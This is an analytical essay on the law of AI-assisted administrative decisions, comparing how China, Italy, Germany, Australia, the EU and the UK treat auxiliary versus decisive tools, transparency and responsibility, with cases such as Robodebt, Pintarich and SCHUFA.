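# Auxiliary AI in government: lawful use, algorithmic transparency and traceable responsibility

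## What the three principles ask and where they come from

Public bodies in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, answer questions from the public, flag suspicious claims and draft official letters. Governments that do this tend to say the same three things about it: the tool only assists an official, who makes the decision; people can find out how the tool works; and a named official or an identifiable public body is responsible for the result.

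The formula matters most for administrative decisions, in which a public body determines a person's rights or duties in a particular case, such as by granting a permit or stopping a benefit. A tool is auxiliary if an official may use its output but remains free to decide otherwise. It is decisive if its output determines the decision, either formally, because the law allows automated decisions, or in practice, because officials approve whatever the tool produces.

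Finding out how a tool works can mean two things. System-level transparency means public information about what a tool is, what it is for and how it works in general. Decision-level explanation means telling the person affected why her case came out as it did. Responsibility also has two parts, answerability (the duty to explain and justify a decision) and liability (the duty to pay for the harm it does).

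A system can easily meet one of these principles without meeting another. A program that computes a parking fine from a published table is fully transparent but not auxiliary. A tool can also be formally auxiliary even though the agency (the public body that uses it) does not know how it works and only the provider (the body that develops or supplies it) could explain it.

Versions of the formula appear in quite different legal systems. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* states that "People, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions". *Strategy and oversight*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, requires agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI and lists "clear accountabilities" among its principles. Italy included the formula in Article 14 of its 2025 law on AI. China's version, from October 2025, is a single document with a fairly full list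 of duties, so it is easier than most to check for what the formula contains and lacks.

### The Chinese guidelines of October 2025

The Chinese text concerns large models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of data. The most familiar kind, the language model, learns to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, summarise files and draft documents. It can also present false content as fact, an error known as hallucination.

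Chinese local governments deployed these systems without waiting for rules on them. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had already deployed.

On 10 October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning body, published *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which cover the government sector. The two bodies offer the text to departments as a "work orientation and basic reference" and intend to adjust it as practice develops. Many of its sentences use "shall", but it contains no penalties or enforcement procedure. Departments may choose among 13 scenarios in four groups.

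| Group | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Government services | Question answering; help with paperwork, including form pre-filling and AI-assisted review; matching people and firms with policies that benefit them |
| Social governance | Inspection patrols with drones, cameras and sensors; assisted law enforcement and supervision; prediction of market risks |
| Government office work | Drafting documents; retrieving information; assigning incoming tasks |
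| Assisted decision-making | Disaster warning; emergency response; policy assessment; AI-assisted review of projects |

The name of the last group is a little misleading, because its scenarios mostly concern disasters, policies and projects. The tools closest to decisions about individual people are in other groups. The paperwork tool helps staff review an applicant's materials, and the law-enforcement tool looks up similar precedents and recommends how to handle the case.

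For all of these, departments must "implement the 'supportive' positioning" of large models (辅助型 in Chinese, also translated as "auxiliary"). The guidelines contain little else on this point. They don't define "supportive" or set a test for it, such as a minimum amount of time or information the official must have, or a duty to record why she followed the tool's advice.

The duty to review content is more detailed, but it applies where departments serve the public and enterprises, and it leaves them much choice. They must take reasonable measures, "including" manual review, real-time risk control of the output and cross-checks between several models. On a natural reading, having one model check another could sometimes be enough, without human review.

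Departments must display risk warnings prominently on the interface so that users know the limits of the service, and they must label the model's output. They must also comply with China's filing rules. For common uses such as question answering, they should adopt only models that the provider has filed with the cyberspace authorities.

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), outlines how filing works. A provider whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Generative services with the same potential also need a security assessment. Applications for large models go through the provincial cyberspace office to the national one, which then publishes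 a filing number. A service that only calls a model already on file registers instead of filing.

Public bodies also go through this filing process. In August 2026 the Ministry of Water Resources announced that a model from its own information center had cleared it, according to China Daily's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026). But filing mainly informs the regulator, and it concerns the model or the service. Someone whose application a city office refused would learn from the public entry that the model exists, but hardly anything about how the office used it.

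On responsibility, the guidelines require departments to test a tool before launch and fix any problems they find. The tests must cover the model's algorithms, its generated content, the application's functions, the configuration, the connected data and possible vulnerabilities. After launch, departments must keep logs and audit them regularly, though the guidelines do not specify what the logs must contain or how long to keep them. A "safety and security responsibility system" must set out the duties of everyone who processes data, trains the model or applies it.

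These are duties to prevent leaks, attacks and harmful content. No clause assigns blame when a tool contributes to a wrong decision about a person. General administrative law presumably fills the gap, but the guidelines do not set out how to divide responsibility between the official, the agency and the provider. In principle, county governments and those below them should use the models of the level above rather than build their own. This widens the gap, because the office that signs a decision will often have had no part in choosing the model.

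Press coverage made the text sound firmer than it is. In *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation*, a summary published eight days after the guidelines, Lin (2025) lists "algorithmic transparency" among their requirements and describes AI as remaining an "auxiliary" tool "rather than a decision-maker". The full translation contains no general duty of algorithmic transparency. The closest provisions are the warnings, the labels, the filing, a duty to record where training data came from, and an instruction to communicate the role of AI objectively to the public. None of these requires an agency to disclose how a tool reaches its outputs in general or how it reached a particular one. Lin also added the contrast with a decision-maker, which is a fair interpretation of the guidelines' word "supportive".

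### What followed in 2026

No binding successor that covers government models across the board seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Several narrower or softer texts did.

On 8 May the same two bodies and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued implementation opinions on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the official definition of an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. An agent carries out a series of linked steps and operates other software, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) notes that e-government and the judiciary are among the 19 priority scenarios.

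The opinions come closer than the guidelines to defining who decides. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, they distinguish decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take alone, and they reserve "ultimate decision-making authority" to the user. In a government office, however, the user will often be the official, whose right to overrule the software does not directly benefit the citizen affected by the decision. The opinions only encourage developers to explore ways of making agents' behaviour traceable in key scenarios.

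The October guidelines tell departments to keep large models "supportive" but also encourage them to explore agents. These aims are in some tension, because *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a joint report by CAICT and Peking University, defines a government agent as a system that can, among other things, decide independently.

The most concrete text is a draft mandatory national standard for government mobile apps. 中央网信办 opened it for comment from 26 June to 25 August in its official notice, *事关政务移动互联网应用程序 相关国标公开征求意见* (2026). According to 袁 (2026), in *如何接入AI服务有规定！政务App强制国标征求意见*, an agency whose app includes an AI service would have to keep complete records of user interactions, model responses and human interventions. For agents, it would also have to log decision paths, tool calls and access to data. The stated aim is to let auditors trace the whole process and determine who is responsible. These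 requirements go well beyond the general duty to keep logs in the October guidelines.

The standard would also have more legal force. It supports measures on government apps that the State Council's General Office issued in January 2026 (李 and 黄, 2026, *政务App多头采集、过度留痕*). 南方都市报's editorial *以国标根治“指尖之累”，让政务App回归服务本位* (2026) points out that such administrative measures bind only weakly, whereas the authorities can enforce a mandatory standard. But no final version seems to have come out yet, and the draft covers apps and mini-programs. It would probably not cover the desktop software in back offices, where officials prepare many administrative decisions.

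Other standards are further off or less specific. A mandatory standard on agent security only entered the drafting plan in July 2026, and *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) describes its target as agents that serve the public. An industry standard on AI risk management (YD/T 7173-2026) has been in force since 1 November. It lists transparency, explainability and accountability among eight required properties, but it is not specific to government, and the "T" in its number marks it as recommended. Its transparency requirement is also undemanding. According to *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026), developers meet it by labelling and watermarking generated content, which tells readers that a machine produced the content but not how or why.

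Some standards for government models predate the guidelines. *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求*, from the Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会), dates from July 2025 and is an association standard, not a national one. A security vendor's article on the news site 环球网 mentions a specification for government models from the national cybersecurity standards committee, against which the vendor tested one province's assistant in 2025. The article is an advertisement, so I would be cautious about inferring the specification's legal status from it.

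China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, so a statute may eventually follow.

Some practitioners already hold themselves to a stricter rule than the written one. A participant in a symposium at Beijing Normal University, covered by 王 (2026) in *政务AI落地的一线答卷与未解之题*, said that a human reviewer must confirm every review result that affects people's vital interests. 洪 (2026), writing from Heilongjiang's provincial party school in *领会和把握“十五五”时期战略部署|人工智能+政务服务 政府示范 引领人工智能广泛应用*, proposes similar protection as a general safeguard: compulsory filing of every algorithm that agencies use for administrative decisions, outside audits of fairness and accuracy, and a right of human review and final decision wherever automation affects major interests. The proposal dates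 from August 2026, after the October guidelines, so 洪 presumably does not think the guidelines had already secured these protections.

### An invented case: the housing-benefit office

In this invented example, an office pays part of the rent of people on low incomes, who apply with a tenancy contract, payslips and bank statements. The office has bought a tool that summarises each file, gives it a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100 and drafts the decision letter. A caseworker reads the result, changes the letter if she sees reason to, and signs it. The letter grants or refuses the benefit, so it is an administrative decision. The office is the agency, and the software company that sold it the tool is the provider.

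Part of the decision leaves the caseworker no choice. If the law sets an income limit of 1,800 a month, an applicant who earns 2,000 has no claim. A rule-based program can handle this part. A programmer writes the condition into the code, the same input always gives the same output, and anybody who can read the code can see why. Other parts of the decision involve discretion, which is room to choose between lawful outcomes. The office may accept a late application if the applicant had a good reason, and two conscientious caseworkers could disagree about what counts as a good reason.

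The fraud score is produced by machine learning. The provider took old files, each marked with whether investigators had found fraud, and had a program work out which combinations of features best separated the two groups. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and it may be hard to put into words. A file that scores 80 looks more like the old fraud cases than one that scores 40. A score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud only if the provider has checked that about 80 in every 100 files with that score were fraudulent.

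A language model writes the summary and the letter, and it can make a different kind of error, such as leaving out the one document that mattered or stating an income that appears nowhere in the file.

Real offices use tools much like this one. Shenzhen's list of 50 government uses of AI (深圳市政府, *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*) includes a system that reads the medical bills in work-injury claims and filters out treatments unrelated to the injury. Another system pre-checks firms' applications for special funds, helps with the first review and generates the review report. *深圳发布15个政务领域人工智能应用场景 人机协同服务新形态将不断涌现* (樊, 2026) describes a later list, which adds AI review of claims on a workers' mutual-aid scheme. The city thinks it could adapt this use of AI to support for people on low incomes.

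*新闻发布｜“人工智能+”政务，让企业群众好办事少跑路解难题* (曲, 张 and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in Heilongjiang verify whether a person is alive, married or insured. On the province's public hotline, an agent also works out which office should handle a complaint, which staff used to do. Routing a complaint does not determine anyone's rights, so it is not an administrative decision. But a wrong entry for "alive" or "married" could easily decide a benefit claim, even if an official signs the letter.

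In the hypothetical office, the letter has the agency's name and the caseworker's signature but does not mention the provider or the score.

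## Lawful use: when an authority may rely on a tool

The caseworker's signature makes the housing-benefit letter look like any other decision of the office. Whether the letter is lawful depends on three separate questions: whether the office may use the tool at all, whether it may let the tool decide, and whether the tool applies the law correctly.

Whether a computer may decide a case and whether it applies the law correctly are separate questions. One office may have a statute that expressly lets a computer decide, yet run a program that still uses last year's income limit. Another may have a flawless program but no such statute, so a refusal that no official considered could be invalid even though its content is right. Calling a tool auxiliary concerns only who decides, not whether the tool gets the law right.

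### What public law asks of the decision-maker

Courts and legislatures developed the relevant rules with human officials in mind. A statute usually gives a power to a named office-holder, and only she, or someone to whom she has validly delegated it, may use it. Where the law leaves her a choice, she must make it herself in each case. She may follow a guideline, but a court can set her decision aside if she treats the guideline as binding, which common-law systems call "fettering" her discretion. She must weigh the matters the law makes relevant and, in many systems, give reasons.

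The housing office's tool could lead the caseworker to break any of these rules. If her manager tells her to refuse every late application with a fraud score above 70, nobody exercises the discretion that the law gave the office. If the summary omits a hospital letter that explains the delay, she fails to weigh a relevant matter, however carefully she reads the summary. And if she gives only "risk score 80" as her reason for a refusal, the applicant would hardly know what to dispute.

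None of this forbids tools as such. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compared eleven legal systems and found that most have no general law authorising public bodies to automate. In the UK, the working assumption is that agencies may use AI under their ordinary powers unless they breach human-rights law, data-protection law or the common-law principles of legality, fairness and rationality. Dutch public bodies may likewise choose whether to use an algorithm to support their work, unless a statute provides otherwise. An agency that wants a tool only for support therefore rarely has much trouble finding legal permission to use one.

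Austrian law requires an authorised person to sign written decisions. The country's Constitutional Court therefore lets a tool make the decision itself only under a specific law that attributes the decision to the competent authority and waives the signature. The court's rulings concerned programs with fixed rules, and the debate about AI is still open.

Australia draws a similar line. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which helps agencies prepare instructions for new legislation, counts a system that recommends, summarises or matches data as automated decision-making. But it asks for express legislative authority only where the system itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. The authorising provision must also nominate a natural person with ultimate responsibility, and the law then typically treats the computer's decision as that person's.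 The note is a little inconsistent here, because its list of usual nominees includes "the entity itself". It is not official policy, but it describes what parliamentary committees will look for.

A clause like this deals with the rule about who holds the power by attributing a decision to the head of a department, but it cannot ensure that she considered the matter. The committees therefore check whether a system would apply preset criteria inflexibly to decisions that call for judgement on the merits. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel gives examples of such decisions, including whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts", and tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating them.

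### Italy: from refusal to support only

Italian courts had to decide when an authority may rely on an algorithm, and they had very little legislation to guide them. The education ministry recruited large numbers of teachers under a school reform, Law 107/2015, and used an algorithm to assign them to posts. Some of the teachers went to court.

The regional administrative court of Lazio rejected the method outright. According to *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026), the court held that an algorithm, even one that people have set in advance, can never secure the protections of Law 241/1990, Italy's general law on administrative procedure. On this view, the program's accuracy hardly matters, because the teacher is entitled to have an official conduct the procedure.

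The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, disagreed in judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019. It accepted full automation for "serial or standardised procedures" that use certain and objectively verifiable data and leave no room for discretion. In these procedures, people write the rules beforehand and the computer only applies them to sort a large number of cases. The court considered this compatible with Article 97 of the Constitution, which requires public offices to work well and impartially. The teachers in that case still won, because the ministry had not made it possible to understand how the algorithm distributed the posts.

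The Lazio and Council of State approaches evidently overlapped for a time. Galetta and D'Ancona present the Lazio view as the older one, but the Lazio judgment they cite for it, number 10964, is from September 2019, five months after the Council had ruled.

In judgment 8472 of December 2019 the Council of State went further. It saw no reason of principle to confine algorithms to decisions without discretion, and replaced that limit with three requirements:

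- **Knowability.** People must be able to learn that an algorithm is in use and to "decipher its logic", for which the court thought they should also have access to the source code. Galetta and D'Ancona trace this to the ordinary duty to give reasons.
- **Non-exclusivity.** An official must be able to check the automated result and confirm or refute it. The court drew here on the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, whose Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.
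- **Non-discrimination.** The agency must correct sources of inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects, for instance on grounds of ethnic origin or health.

Non-exclusivity is hard to reconcile with the full automation that the same court had approved in April. One way to reconcile them is to locate the human contribution in oversight of the algorithm rather than in individual decisions. Galetta and D'Ancona infer from the case law that an agency must select and verify the algorithm beforehand and keep testing, updating and refining it. If that were enough, an official could satisfy the requirement by supervising the program without opening any particular file. This would be much weaker than human review of each decision, and the court's language about validating or refuting "the automated decision" suggests that such review is required.

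Parliament then adopted the courts' principles. For public procurement, Article 30 of the 2023 Public Contracts Code requires a human contribution that can control, validate or refute the automated decision. For public administration in general, Article 14 of Law 132 of 23 September 2025 requires AI to be "instrumental and supportive" and to leave the official free to make up her own mind. The official "remains solely responsible" for the measure. Agencies must also ensure that the people concerned know how the AI works and that its use is traceable.

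Article 14 is stricter than the case law because it allows AI only to support a decision, even when the law leaves the authority no choice. Judgment 2270 would have let a program decide such a case alone. Article 14 is also narrower, since it applies only to AI. The Italian law borrows its definition from the EU AI Act, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs. A program that only executes rules written by people probably falls outside this definition, so the principles developed by the courts would still govern it.

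Under the two regimes together, a fixed-rule program may sometimes issue a decision by itself but a language model may not, which is a fairly sensible result. The housing office could use its drafting tool in Italy as long as the caseworker made the decision herself. But Article 14 provides no test for whether she did, and she is solely responsible either way.

### Germany's two conditions and China's missing one

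Section 35a of Germany's general Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, as Ferrari Zumbini explains. Discretion is freedom to choose the outcome. A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether the facts meet a vague criterion, such as a candidate's suitability.

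Section 35a allows full automation only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or assessment. Once a law permitted it, a German office could automatically refuse applicants whose income is above the limit of 1,800, but section 35a would not let it automate the decision on whether an applicant had a good reason for being late. In Italy, judgment 2270 relied on much the same distinction but did not require a specific statute first.

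The German section has a gap, however. It covers only full automation, although the Act has recognised partly automated decisions since 1976. The two conditions no longer apply if an official approves the program's proposals, even if she approves every one. A strict rule on full automation may therefore give agencies a reason to keep a human in the procedure in name only.

China has no comparable provision. Wang (2026), in *China*, finds no general legal basis for automated administrative decisions in either the constitution or statute, and no legal definition of them. He finds no prohibition either, and lawyers generally believe that agencies may partly automate their decisions. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) comes closest to a rule. Article 24 requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions to be transparent and fair. Article 33 applies the PIPL to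 state organs unless its section on them provides otherwise. That section contains nothing on automated decisions, so Wang deduces that agencies must also follow Article 24, including its rights to an explanation and to refuse a decision made without human participation.

The deduction is sound, but it fills only part of the gap. The PIPL regulates how agencies process personal data. It does not empower a machine to decide in place of an office-holder, and it leaves open what happens to discretion. The October 2025 guidelines, which describe AI's role as "supportive" without defining the term, do not settle these points either.

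Courts have given little guidance. Wang's claim that no citizen has yet sued the government over automated administrative decision-making seems too strong, unless he means only fully automated decisions or suits that challenge automation itself. 刘 (2022), in *行政裁量中的技术控制*, cites a Zhuhai appeal over a traffic fine in which the police argued that they could not adjust the amount because they could not change the provincial platform's settings. 刘 regards this as a typical failure to exercise discretion. In a Shanghai case, a driver disputed the reliability of a sonar device that detects illegal honking, and the court accepted police evidence that a national body had tested such devices.

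The best-known scandal outside the courts is the "red code" affair of 2022. When people planned to protest about a banking fraud, local authorities in Henan turned their COVID-19 health codes red, which restricted their movement. A few low-ranking officials were demoted. Officials themselves misused the system, so a rule giving them, rather than the software, the final decision would not have protected anyone.

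The Zhuhai fine bears on an older dispute about whether a program can exercise discretion. 刘 describes both sides, drawing partly on German scholarship. Opponents argue that discretion exists so that officials can respond to all the circumstances of a case, and that a standardised program cannot do this. Defenders reply that agencies already steer discretion with guidelines linking typical facts to typical outcomes, and that a program is such a guideline in code. They add that officials also consider only the main circumstances, and that a well-made program might overlook fewer of them.

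The defenders have a good point about routine cases, where people may care more about equal treatment than about the exact size of a small fine. Their comparison fails when a case does not fit the rule, because an official can depart from a guideline, but a program allows no departure unless somebody has built it in. The Zhuhai police's program apparently allowed none. According to 刘, Nanjing's environmental bureau did better by setting penalties both with software and in a meeting of officials, then comparing the two to catch large deviations. 刘 would require a legal basis for fully automated discretion and confine it to granting benefits. This is more permissive than section 35a, which excludes discretion altogether.

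### Is a machine-made letter a decision?

These rules all assume that a decision exists. An Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), tested that assumption. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax official entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000 and describing it as inclusive of interest. The official did not check the letter before it went out. Mr Pintarich paid, and the tax office later demanded further interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

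The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision ordinarily needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter supplied only the outward expression. Justice Kerr dissented, observing that complex decisions made without human mental processes were becoming normal. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt.

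The majority's rule follows from the principle that power lies with the office-holder, and it can help citizens as well as agencies. If nobody considered an application, a computer-generated refusal may not count as one, and the office still has to decide. But the recipient of a letter, unlike the agency, does not know how it was produced. Under the majority's rule, the agency can disown a favourable letter after the recipient has relied on it. The rule may also limit judicial review, much of which requires a decision to review. On this point, the dissent seems the better guide for offices that send thousands of letters.

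If the housing caseworker signs the draft unread, her signature is an outward expression with little mental process behind it. On the majority's reasoning, her examination of the file would be more than a safeguard, because without it there might be no valid decision.

Parliament can avoid the problem by statute, and often has. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a University of Technology Sydney submission, reports that 46 provisions in federal statutes let a computer make decisions as of 2024. It criticises these provisions as ad hoc and often lacking any safeguards. Where such a provision applies, the computer's output counts as a decision even though no person thought about it.

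### Robodebt: the wrong rule, correctly executed

Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, failed for a different reason. The welfare agency pays many benefits fortnightly, based on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights and compared this average with the earnings they had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not show otherwise, the agency demanded money back.

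For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in all, then stop working and claim a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefit, producing a debt she does not owe.

The legal test was what she had actually earned in each fortnight, which an average cannot establish. In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that a debt calculated from such an average had no valid basis. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.7 billion or more, raised against more than 400,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, found in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

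The program's arithmetic was correct, and it used no machine learning and was simple enough to explain. An official using the same method on a calculator would have produced the same unlawful demands. Calling the tool auxiliary and having a caseworker sign every letter would not have given the debts a legal basis unless the caseworker had also checked the payslips. A clause authorising computer decisions would not have given them one either, because such a clause lets a computer apply the welfare statute but not replace it.

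A tool that was lawful at launch can also become unlawful when the law changes. Brennan and colleagues point to the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which software suspended and cancelled jobseekers' payments. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over cancellation, but the software went on cancelling payments as before. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found cancellations unlawful in a report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". A check at launch would have missed this error, so an agency has to repeat the check whenever the law changes.

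The financial aftermath of Robodebt has lasted into 2026. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle Knox, a later class action. A year later Parliament passed a bill granting those payments certain exemptions, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site OPAX.

### Where Australia's reform stands

Wider legal reform has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor it. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, fully or in principle. As of early December 2026, no general framework is in force.

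The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 and published a summary of submissions, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), that August. Brennan and colleagues complained in May 2026 that the government had communicated nothing on the subject since the consultation. They overlooked the summary, but their larger complaint holds because the summary did not propose legislation.

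Meanwhile, the government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, would have allowed computer programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and form a "state of mind". Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent in Australian law. They proposed prohibiting such automation except where the discretion clearly benefits the person concerned. The government argued that the automation clauses would help the scheme provide high-quality, efficient and timely services. UTS (2026), the same university, objected that the bill required guidance on automation without specifying what that guidance should contain.

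Parliament had passed the NDIS changes by late August (NDIS, 2026). Amendments may have altered the automation clauses before they passed, but the independent MP Kate Chaney told the House in September that the government was introducing automated tools to determine both eligibility and the level of support (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026).

Aged care created more immediate pressure. Brennan and colleagues report that human assessors had to accept the funding level an assessment tool produced, and that people had lodged 834 requests for review by March 2026. This is close to a textbook case of surrendered discretion, except that the rules required it. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to a correction. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) objects that the correction covers only results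 that are "clearly incorrect".

In July the government put Attorney-General Michelle Rowland in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Industry Minister Tim Ayres spoke of transparency and a clear code of practice across the public service (The Nightly, *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*). A code could be weaker than the legislation the Royal Commission had in mind if no one can enforce it.

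Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally bar the automation of discretionary judgements, require a risk assessment before an agency automates, and guarantee that a human can override high-risk systems. It would confer no new power to automate, so an agency would still need authority from another statute. This separates permission to automate from the conditions for doing so, which the existing computer clauses often fail to do. OPAX records no further stage since the bill's introduction.

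From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require agencies to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the Attorney-General's Department. People may learn more about automation from these policies, but the duty does not limit which decisions an agency may automate.

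## Telling an auxiliary system from a decisive one

Italy's Article 14, Germany's section 35a and the Chinese guidelines all depend on the difference between a tool that helps an official and a tool that decides. None of them has a test for cases where an official signs a decision that software mostly produced. Data-protection law and the newer rules on AI do have tests, but these were written for other purposes, and the same tool can fall under one and not another.

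| Rule | Key words | What it catches | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Significant decisions in which no person takes a real part | Prohibition, unless a statute, a contract or explicit consent allows the decision |
| EU Court of Justice, SCHUFA ruling | The recipient "draws strongly" on a score | Scores that largely settle what someone else decides | Article 22 applies to the score itself |
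| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Significant decisions that a person merely waves through | Permission with safeguards, and a stricter rule for sensitive data |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "materially influencing the outcome" | AI for listed purposes, unless one of four exceptions applies | Duties on the provider and the agency |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "a principal basis" | AI whose output is a main ground for a significant decision | Minimum practices, such as testing before use |
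| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | "assists or replaces the judgment" of officials | Nearly every tool that contributes to an administrative decision | Duties that grow with the expected impact |

The tests differ in breadth partly because they have different consequences. Article 22 prohibits the decisions it covers, so a broad reading would stop many ordinary procedures. The Canadian directive mostly requires paperwork and safeguards, so it can cover almost everything without the same disruption.

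### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit has legal effects. The article covers every kind of automated processing, from a program that only compares an income with a limit of 1,800 to a machine-learning model. For a public body, the most useful exception applies when a statute authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards for the person concerned.

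Whether the article applies then depends on the word "solely". In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities said that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. They rejected the literal reading, which would let an agency avoid the article by having somebody click "approve".

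This closes the most obvious loophole, but it concerns what the official does, not how much the tool influences the decision. If a caseworker has full authority and opens every file but still follows the fraud score nearly every time, her decisions would probably fall outside Article 22.

The Court of Justice addressed the problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The company described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

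The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the woman would have rights only against the bank, which lacked the information the scoring company had to explain the score.

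The gap is smaller in the housing office because one agency answers for both the score and the letter. It would reappear if the provider ran the score on its own servers and kept the method secret. In either case, the broad meaning of "decision" does not obviously require two organisations.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public body later the same month. The employment service used a program to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and advisers used the estimate when assigning people to groups that received different kinds of support. The court asked how far the estimate determined the assignment, and the fact that an adviser formally took the last step did not settle this.

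Neither court put a number on "strongly". A finding like "in almost all cases" is persuasive but can mislead. Suppose caseworkers refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with a score above 80. They may be deferring to the score, or they may have read the files and found good grounds to refuse 95 of them. Telling which requires knowing what the same caseworkers would have done without the score, or what they do when it is wrong.

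Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, because it appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission come next. The present Article 22 stands until those talks end.

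### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour).

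So the Act writes into law what the European authorities had only inferred from the word "solely". It also adds profiling as a factor, which concerns the tool. A caseworker's ten-minute review of a file would presumably count for less if she mostly looked at a fraud score than if she mostly looked at a payslip.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, gives some guidance. It says reviewers should play an active part, have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, weigh and interpret it, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. Ministers can also make regulations declaring certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. That power could settle doubtful cases, or it could lower the standard for a whole class of decisions without any change in what officials do.

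The consequences are milder than in the EU. A British public body may generally take solely automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A housing office would soon have to follow them, because an applicant who explains her lateness with a hospital letter has put health data in the file.

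### Material influence: the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and attaches duties to them, including accuracy, documentation and human oversight. It does not prohibit automated decisions in general. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

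The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how to apply this entry. It lists housing benefits as an example of essential assistance but excludes tax remission, even though remission may help people just as much, because the Commission does not regard it as a benefit or service as such.

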